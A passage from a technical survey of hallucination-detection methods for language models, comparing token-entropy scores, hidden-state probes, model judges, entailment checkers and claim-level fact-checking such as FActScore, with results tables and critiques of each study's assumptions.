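The method has two mathematical guarantees. First, if the calibration set contains L correct outputs, the chance that the estimated F is off by ε or more at any point is at most 2exp(−2Lε²). For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 correct outputs are enough, or 74 if each has at least ten tokens. Second, with a suitable threshold, the chances of missing a hallucinated output and of flagging a correct one both fall exponentially towards zero as outputs get longer.

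The theorem's guarantee of near-certain detection in long outputs depends on a strong assumption. All token entropies in an output must be independent draws from the same fixed distribution, either one for correct outputs or one for hallucinated outputs, and the second must have a higher mean and a higher maximum. Villani and colleagues accept that token entropies are not strictly independent, but it is harder to defend assigning a whole output to one distribution. The theorem covers outputs that are hallucinated throughout, whereas a 300-token biography with one wrong birth year is mostly correct text, and nearly all of its entropies will look like those of a correct output. Each further correct sentence reduces the error's effect on the mean entropy, so this kind of hallucination becomes harder to detect as the output gets longer.

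Even under the assumption, the guarantee is weak at ordinary lengths. The bound on the chance of flagging a correct output is

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)²/(log d)²),

where m is the number of tokens, d is the size of the vocabulary, and μ − μ₀ is the margin between the threshold and the mean entropy of correct outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a margin of 0.1, the bound does not fall to 5% until the output has about 20,000 tokens. The true rate may be far lower, but only experiments can establish that.

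Villani and colleagues ran ten models on eight question sets, with up to 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. The entropies of correct and hallucinated answers differed significantly in 72 combinations, but the differences were small. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions had a median of 0.10, so the distributions overlap heavily. CES had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.79 with Llama-3-8B and 0.62 to 0.74 with GPT-4o-mini. All 16 of these results were within about 0.02 of perplexity's, though over all 80 combinations CES did not differ significantly from several methods that need further samples.

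The tests used the same answers for calibration and scoring, which would normally make the results look too good. The effect is probably slight here, because a version of CES that calibrated on all the answers, without any labels, did equally well. Knowing which calibration answers were correct therefore added almost nothing to the ranking. The main practical advantage of CES over perplexity is its common scale.

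### Correct words that look like guesses

A model can also give a word low probability because it could have expressed the same content in other ways. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content. At each position it takes the most probable alternatives to the chosen token and puts each into the text so far. A second model then classifies the result as agreeing with the original, contradicting it, or neither. CCP is

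(probability of agreeing tokens) / (probability of agreeing and contradicting tokens).

Suppose a model calls Curie a "renowned" physicist, giving that word a probability of 0.20, "famous" 0.45 and "celebrated" 0.25. All three words mean much the same thing here, so CCP is 1 and the low token probability no longer counts against "renowned". Now suppose the model writes that she was born in "Kraków" at 0.30, with the spelling "Cracow" at 0.10 and "Warsaw" at 0.50. The two spellings name the same city and "Warsaw" contradicts them, so CCP is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, and the city still counts as uncertain. This correction requires a second model and the probabilities of tokens that the first model did not choose.

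*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CCP and four other scores can locate errors within a text. It uses 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore dataset, which splits each biography into short facts and labels them using Wikipedia. GPT-4o then divided the biographies into 18,785 units, from single function words to names and dates, and transferred the labels to them. For example, in "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949", "American" is correct and the date is false. Yeh and colleagues checked the labels by hand. About 15% of the units were false.

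Seventeen open models then computed token probabilities for the biographies, and each unit's score was the average over its tokens. ChatGPT had written the biographies, so the experiment may understate what its own probabilities would have revealed. The experiment tested CCP, negative log-probability, entropy, and two scores that use more context. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) gives a token more weight if deleting it changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus scores only keywords, such as names and numbers, and adjusts for how common each word is. It also uses the model's attention weights to carry uncertainty forward from earlier words, which requires white-box access.

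The preprint of *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the following results for Llama-3-8B, with each threshold set to maximise F1. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the 15% error rate.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | about 62% |
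| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | about 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | about 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | about 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | about 26% |

The first three scores flag far too much. CCP reached its best F1 by flagging essentially everything, although its precision measured across all thresholds was higher than that of plain log-probability, at 0.25 against 0.17. Focus did best with all seventeen models, but more than 60% of its flags were wrong. In six model families with two sizes each, the larger model usually improved the results by less than 0.01.

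One reason for the false alarms is that a text can often continue in several true ways. A biography of the actress Taral Hicks mentions films "such as" *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. Yeh and colleagues point out that each title has a fairly low probability after "such as", even though all three are correct, because any of them could come first. The low probability reflects a choice among true claims, and a detector that uses only token probabilities cannot distinguish this from a guess among false ones. CCP does not fully solve this problem, because the films are not different wordings of one claim.

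A word's position in its sentence causes further mistakes. The models were less confident at the start of a sentence, but only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, the model was less certain of the opening "Fernandinho began" than of "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" at the end, which the study treats as hallucinated, because the words "Ukrainian club" had already made the team's name easy to predict. Focus flagged the phrase by carrying uncertainty forward from "Ukrainian club", but the same step raised its false alarms late in sentences. Yeh and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are an unreliable basis for a detector, and recommend adding information from the model's internal states.

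## The view that a model's hidden states reveal errors

The internal states that Yeh and colleagues recommend contain much more information than token probabilities. In a model with seven billion parameters, a token's hidden state at each layer typically has about 4,000 numbers, while its probability is a single number. The hidden states may therefore represent a statement as doubtful even when its wording is confident. If so, a probe could detect the error from one output, without outside sources.

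Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that hidden states should reveal errors because a model needs some record of whether the last statement was true to predict what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of other planets. The model may still write the falsehood, because it cannot take back a token it has already written. In one of their examples, a model writes that Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, is "in the republic of", a phrase that often precedes the names of African countries. Morocco is not a republic, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly, and it writes "Niger".

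### How to build a probe

Researchers first collect outputs, often by having the model answer a few thousand questions, and label each one, for example by comparing it with a reference answer. They then choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the answer, and save the hidden state there for each output. Each output is represented by a list of numbers, h, and has a label, y, which is 1 if the output is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct.

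The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in h, and a constant b, and it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability of hallucination. With a hidden state of just two numbers, 0.8 and −1.2, weights of 1.5 and −1.0, and b = −0.5, the total is 1.9 and p is 0.87. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum over all labelled outputs of

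L(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which penalises confident mistakes most. Researchers usually repeat this for several layers and keep the one that works best on outputs held back from training. To score a new output, the probe needs only a hidden state that the model has already computed, so the extra computation is negligible.

A probe learns any pattern that correlates with the labels. If the wrong answers in the training set mostly concern obscure people, a probe that detects obscurity will score well. Most disagreement about probes is over which pattern they learn.

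### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network with three hidden layers that outputs the probability that a statement is true. They trained it on 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The probe's input was the hidden state of the model under study at the last token of each sentence.

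Each test of the SAPLMA probe used a topic left out of its training. With Llama-2-7B's middle layer, which worked best, the probe classified an average of 83% of the sentences correctly as true or false, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older model, the best layer gave 71%. Prompting OPT to judge the sentences, with a few examples, gave 54%. The same classifier also gave 54% when applied to sentence representations from BERT, a much smaller language model, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal which sentences were true. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

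The probe did worse on sentences that OPT had written. Three people fact-checked 245 of these, and on them the probe had an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76 at its best layer. Choosing a better threshold raised the accuracy to 71%. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked whether each sentence was true.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results and then tried harder tests. Many of the original false sentences were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". When they used false sentences that were about as probable to the model as the true ones, the best average accuracy for Llama 2 was 77%. They then had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 56% to 59%, depending on the layer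 and model, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This selection leaves every question with about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the probe cannot use the question's difficulty to predict errors, as probes normally can. It has to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. The low accuracy suggests that probes in other experiments may rely heavily on information about the question.

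### Where in an answer the signal is strongest

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes at every layer and token position, using greedy outputs from four models on ten datasets. They found a strong signal at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The signal weakened as the answer began, then peaked at what they call the exact answer tokens, which would change whether the answer is correct if they were replaced. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer tokens are those that make up "Hartford". Earlier probes had mostly used the last token of the output, which in a long answer may come well after the relevant word.

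The table gives AUROC for two models. The last row is a baseline that needs no probe and uses the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

| Position | Mistral-7B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of output | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
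| Lowest token score in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The choice of token position matters a lot for Mistral but little for Llama on trivia, where the probe's lead over the plain token score is also small. Finding the exact answer takes a second step, for which Orgad and colleagues used a language model. A biography with thirty claims has no single exact answer to find. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills.

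They next tested how well the hidden states of one output predict the model's other answers to the same question. They sampled 30 further answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Using only the hidden states of the greedy output, a probe could identify the questions that would get more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. One output's hidden states can therefore partly replace a set of samples, but they are much less useful for detecting an error that the model tends to repeat. Kossen and colleagues (2024) similarly train probes to predict semantic entropy.

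### Correct answers that the output lacks

Hidden states may also contain a correct answer that the model did not write. Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of choosing, for some groups of questions that the model rarely or only sometimes answered correctly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, with about 50 candidate answers. When the model gave a wrong answer, a probe on the last layer identified the right one 74% of the time in one condition, compared with about 2% by chance.

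*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that uses two probes on a model's hidden states. One predicts the answer the model will output, the other predicts the correct answer, and a disagreement between them indicates an error. However, the hidden states also represent the numbers in the problem, so a flexible enough probe might do part of the calculation itself instead of reading a finished correct answer from them.

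These results qualify the idea that a single output reveals nothing about the true claims it omits. But the probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* chose from a known list of candidates, and Orgad and colleagues' probe chose from 30 sampled answers. Given only one list of a drug's side effects, neither probe could name the missing ones, because it would have no candidates to choose from.

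### Invented names, dates and citations in long texts

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built probes that score every token as the model writes it. The probes target entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies specific tokens, while a claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

To get labels, Obeso and colleagues prompted five open models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also tested the labelling procedure by inserting 904 errors into paraphrased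 Wikipedia passages. It caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Their linear probe is the logistic regression described above, applied to each token at a layer 95% of the way through the model. Training needs some care, because a label covers a whole span and the error may be in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore has a term for tokens and one for spans:

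loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ L(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ L(yₛ, max pᵢ in s).

The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, so that the far more numerous background tokens do not dominate. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. By the end, a hallucinated span needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a supported span should score low. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's own layers that make the hidden states more useful to the probe.

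The results below are AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact and HealthBench, a set of medical prompts, call for long answers. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
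| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The baseline that uses several samples is a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. The probes clearly beat it on long answers, with much less computation. Their advantage is less consistent on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA against 0.92 for the linear probe, and semantic entropy and the linear probe both scored 0.85 on MATH.

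At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported entities on LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, about 44% of the probe's flags would be correct. Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replaced the answer with an abstention. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers, and they do not consider the method ready for production. The probe also does not target errors in which every entity is real and only the relation between them is false.

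The AUROC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for such imperfect labels. If a fifth of the entities are false and labelling errors occur at random, at the rates found in the Wikipedia check, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.75 against these labels. Either the labels are more accurate on ordinary answers than in that check, or the probes have learned to predict some of the labeller's mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because, under the "Insufficient Information" rule, a real person too obscure for the search to find counts as invented. A probe that responds to obscurity would score higher as a result, while the baselines, which were not trained on the labels, might not.

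### Whether another model's hidden states work as well

Advocates of probes often also claim that a model has privileged knowledge of its own errors, meaning that its hidden states contain information about them that no other model could provide. Obeso and colleagues' results are evidence against a strong version of this claim. When they ran one model's text through another model and applied a probe to the second model's hidden states, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC for a model processing its own text.

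Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested whether hidden states reveal the boundaries of hallucinated spans. Their classifiers label each token as the start of a hallucinated span, its continuation, or neither. The text came from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion) answering PsiloQA questions, and from Mistral-7B's answers in RAGTruth. For each model, whether it had generated the text or was an outside observer, they took hidden states from the ten layer components where correct and hallucinated text differed most on average.

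Starts of spans are rare, so Gupta and Buscaldi rely on the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random detector equals the share of tokens that are starts. For SmolLM2's text that share is 0.024. A classifier using SmolLM2's own hidden states scored 0.362, and the equivalent one using those of Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, scored 0.471. Gemma 2 is the more capable model, which could explain its lead. They therefore reversed the sizes and used SmolLM2 to find errors in Mistral's text:

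| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Sequence network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Sequence network with label rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The label rules score whole sequences of labels, which discourages impossible ones such as a continuation without a start. The smaller outside model does better only with these rules. As Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge, the differences are also small for a test with only 57 span starts and one training run per classifier. Their choice of layers did not help, since ten components picked at random gave equal or better precision, recall and F1 on SmolLM2's text. The experiment shows that a model's own hidden states are not always the best source for detecting its errors, but they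 may still contain private information, because an outside model could do better for other reasons. RAGTruth is also a weak test of private knowledge, because any model can compare the answer with the supplied passage.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) makes the comparison with much larger models. After training on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's own answers were correct, so being the stronger model mattered more than having written the answers.

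Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that such comparisons can hide private information. On average, two of their three models, which had seven to nine billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on one model's hidden states can therefore predict another model's errors by predicting the first model's errors. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on all questions, using hidden states from the end of the question, but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states then gave better predictions than the other model's, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics they had no advantage.

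This is good evidence that models have some private information about facts, probably because each model has learned different facts. Simhi and colleagues likewise found that models hallucinate on different questions. But the 5% figure probably overstates the practical benefit. On the selected questions, any signal that the outside model will succeed points to the wrong answer, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On the full question sets, which are closer to ordinary use, the advantage largely disappeared.

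### Truth or familiarity

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes detect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether its statement is true. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text. This association can lead a model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which Cheang and colleagues count as correct, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born there, which is false. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and guesses.

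To test this, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the errors by how strongly they depended on the subject. Attention is the mechanism through which a token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens. The researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next word changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for these probes and, for comparison, two simpler measures.

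| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Popularity here is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It contains no information about the answer, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as some probes do. A probe can therefore get a high average score mainly because most errors in the test concern obscure subjects. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated overall, but the share was about 29% for the most popular group of subjects. Users' questions probably concern popular subjects more often than a random sample of facts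 does, so the errors that probes miss may be more common in practice than in tests.

The difference also affected how well Llama learned to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

Cheang and colleagues' result follows partly from their method, since they define associated errors by a strong dependence on the subject, which correct answers also tend to have. They acknowledge this for the attention measurements and show that changing other hidden states affects associated errors and correct answers similarly. Their clustering analysis of hidden states covers the last token before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the answer itself. Still, Orgad and colleagues' weak results for repeated errors fit Cheang and colleagues'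 explanation. The remaining AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 suggests that probes detect something besides familiarity, but too little to rely on.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, offer a partial reply. They blocked attention to the key words of the question in 12 models, using four question sets, and checked whether a probe's prediction about the answer changed. It changed in some cases but not others, so only in the first group did the signal depend on the link between question and answer. Sorting cases this way guarantees some difference between the groups, but a separate test supports the distinction. When they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output changed substantially in the first group and hardly at all in the second.

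Signals that depended on the question were more common for popular subjects, while signals from the answer alone were more common for obscure ones. Luo and colleagues used this distinction to combine specialised probes, which improved AUROC by up to 10%. Their results show that probes measure more than a single quantity such as the strength of recall. The experiments did not sort errors by association, so they do not show that probes can separate a correct fact about Obama from a familiar mistake. A signal that remains without the question may also be available to any model that processes the answer, which would help explain why outside models do so well.

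### Who can use hidden states

A company that sells access to its model could probe every answer, but its customers do not receive the hidden states. For this reason, Orgad et al. and Cheang et al. used only open models. The largest model Obeso et al. tested has 70 billion parameters. For the most part, therefore, only the companies that run the strongest commercial models can test how well probes work on them.

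The LoRA probe has another drawback even for those companies, because its adapters can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues reduced this effect on Llama-3.1-8B by penalising changes in the model's token probabilities during training. The probe's AUROC on LongFact stayed at 0.89, and the model's general test scores hardly changed. A linear probe does not change the model but is less accurate.

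As with token probabilities, a customer can fall back on an open model, running it on the finished answer and probing its hidden states. This requires running a second model and loses any information available only inside the original one. Because the open model is assessing the finished text, the customer could also simply ask it whether the answer is true.

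## The view that a text must be checked by a second reader or against sources

On this view, something other than the process that wrote a text has to check it. Where Marie Curie was born is a fact about the world, and neither token probabilities nor hidden states, which reflect how the model produced its answer, can settle it. A model may write a mistake that is common in its training text as confidently as a well-learned fact, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that probes often miss such errors. Supporters differ on how independent the check must be. Some use a new prompt to ask the same model whether the finished answer is true, some ask another model, and some search outside sources for every claim.

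### Asking a model for a verdict

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question and then gave it a second prompt. This prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposed one, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The detector reads the probabilities of the two options. Scaled so that they sum to one, they give

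P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If A has a probability of 0.54 and B 0.36, P(True) is 0.60. The score is still a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer, so the score should not fall merely because the answer could be worded in many ways.

When people had written the candidate answers, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scored at 0.8 were correct. It did worse on its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size found it easier to classify answers that smaller models had written. A likely reason is that a model tends to produce answers to which it gives a high probability, including its mistakes. The gap in its training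 that produced an error also affects its judgment of that error.

A more independent check uses a different model as a judge. Ashuach and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same questions, so this removes only some of the shared errors. A judge with a reference text relies less on its own knowledge. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two graduate students and gpt-5-nano label 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73%. The judge therefore did as well as a person, but the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, so these labels are a weak standard of truth.

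Chen and colleagues also varied how they prompted judges. Numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging several verdicts helped. Asking the judge to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not reliably improve results. Larger judges were better in the Llama family but not in two others, and in the Qwen3 family they were sometimes worse.

### A detector trained on other models' marks

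Judges that write out their reasoning are slow, so some researchers train smaller models to mark errors directly. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a method for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and four other models, the critics, copied out the parts they flagged as wrong. The critics often changed the wording as they copied, so only 64% of their fragments matched the solution exactly. One of the critics, o4-mini, then restored the original wording, which raised the share to 98%.

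Each critic examined a solution several times, and a token's score from that critic is the share of those attempts in which the critic marked it. The training label is a weighted average of the critics' scores:

label for token i = Σₖ wₖ × (critic k's score for token i), with Σₖ wₖ = 1.

Min, Pang and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the squared difference between the combined labels and reference labels on a small validation set. Suppose the critics score a token 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the combined label is 0.5. If the last critic is the most reliable and the weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, the label is 0.775. In the experiment, learned weights raised the F1 of the combined labels from 0.60 to 0.78, because equal weights gave the poor critics as much influence as the good ones.

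Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then learned to predict these labels from about 49,000 solutions. The training loss gives extra weight to wrong tokens, which are rare. The detector scores every token without writing an explanation. The table shows results on Math-500, a set of competition problems, with reference labels from GPT-5 and o3.

| Model | F1 on faulty solutions | Tokens left unmarked in correct solutions |
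|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 0.10 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 0.64 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.49 | 99.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 0.65 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 as critic | 0.47 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B as critic | 0.55 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini as critic | 0.71 | 99.9% |

Even the smallest detector located errors better than three of its four teachers, but it also marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions. That is about 15 false alarms in a 300-token solution, compared with four for the 8B version. Across four sets of mathematics problems, TokenHD-8B had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 for tokens in faulty solutions, 0.04 to 0.09 above the best critic. However, the critics gave only yes-or-no marks, which limits how well they can rank tokens.

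The scores depend heavily on which model wrote the text and on the type of task. On Math-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the F1 of TokenHD-8B fell to 0.41. On programming tasks, which it was not trained on, its F1 was between 0.22 and 0.49. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the programming scores to between 0.57 and 0.74 but hardly changed the score on Gemini's mathematics. The test also leaves out solutions with a wrong final answer in which GPT-5 and o3 found no error, and these may contain the mistakes that are hardest to find.

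Mathematics is well suited to checking without sources, because a careful reader can often test each step against the ones before it. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867" is false, since she was born in Warsaw, but it doesn't contradict itself. To catch the error, a detector trained in the same way on biographies would have to rely on what it had learned about Curie.

### Checking an answer against a document

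If the user has supplied a document, the checker can test whether the document supports the answer. An entailment model does this one claim at a time, estimating how likely the document is to imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett released MiniCheck, a small model trained for this kind of check.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of using such models. One compares the claim with the whole document. Another compares it with each sentence, and accepts the claim only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. The longer the document, the more likely this rule is to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model wrongly flagged a contradiction in 1% of sentences, independently, the rule would reject a true claim in 63% of documents with 100 sentences.

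On biographies, the whole-document method matched or outperformed large judges, using a model with only 184 million parameters. According to the paper, the judge gpt-oss-20b needs more than 100 times as much computation. The paper's estimates for a single pass give a factor of about 29, so the larger figure presumably counts repeated verdicts. On mathematics problems, the judges kept more of the true claims, perhaps because a solution step often follows from the reference material only after some calculation.

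A span tagger checks an answer without first dividing it into claims. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) processes the source and the answer together and classifies each answer token as hallucinated or not. The mmBERT detector that Rykov and colleagues trained on PsiloQA works in much the same way. Neither detector shows which part of the source is relevant to a flagged word.

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, try to supply that link by hiding parts of the answer and recovering them from the source. For example, suppose "Syria" is hidden in the summary "Keonna Thomas was charged with attempting to travel to Syria". If the summary is faithful, a model should be able to find Syria or an equivalent in a matching context in the source. An invented detail has no counterpart there, so the search should fail.

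In training, two mask tokens replace a span of the answer, and an encoder turns these masks and every source token into lists of numbers. The confidence for a source span that runs from token i to token j is

c = sim(first mask, token i) + sim(second mask, token j),

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The method keeps the source span with the highest confidence. Training pushes this confidence above 1.4 for faithful spans and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. To score a new answer, the method masks one token at a time, finds the best-matching source token, and flags the answer token if the confidence is below 0.68.

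The table compares character-level precision (P), recall (R) and F1 on RAGTruth. The third detector is a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained to list the hallucinated spans.

| Detector | Questions: P | R | F1 | Summaries: P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Trained Llama | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

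The masking method has the highest recall on questions but raises many false alarms. It caught 76% of evident additions with no basis in the source, but only 16% of evident contradictions. Yamada and Arase attribute the gap to the similarity between a contradiction and the source passage it contradicts. In one case the method missed, a pharmacists' association had "urged" laws against taking part in executions, according to the answer. In the source, the association opposed such laws, and the method matched the two verbs with a confidence of 0.787.

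The method tends to miss contradictions because it hides each word while scoring it, so a single wrong word gets the same confidence as the right word would have. It can detect a contradiction only if the surrounding words also fit the source badly. Comparing the hidden word with the source word that the method recovers might help, but the comparison would have to accept paraphrases such as "found" for "located". Contradictions make up about a third of the hallucinated text in the summaries and 7% in the answers to questions, which partly explains the lower recall on summaries.

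### Splitting, searching and judging

Most answers come without a source document, so a checker has to find evidence for each claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the standard procedure. It splits an output into claims, which the paper calls atomic facts, and checks each one against a chosen source. The score of an output is its factual precision:

precision = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims).

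A model's FActScore is its average score over the outputs in which it did not decline to answer. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checkers scored ChatGPT at 58% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, at 72%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

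Human checking cost $4 per biography. Min, Krishna and colleagues therefore automated the process with a language model and a search of Wikipedia, and estimated the scores with an error below 2%. That is the error in a model's average score, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, so verdicts on single claims may be much less reliable. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia, so it can be used on a wider range of subjects. It also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.

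Wei and colleagues added a measure of how much an output contains. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give it as follows, where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number a user is assumed to want:

recall up to K = min(S/K, 1).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and factual precision, or 0 if S = 0.

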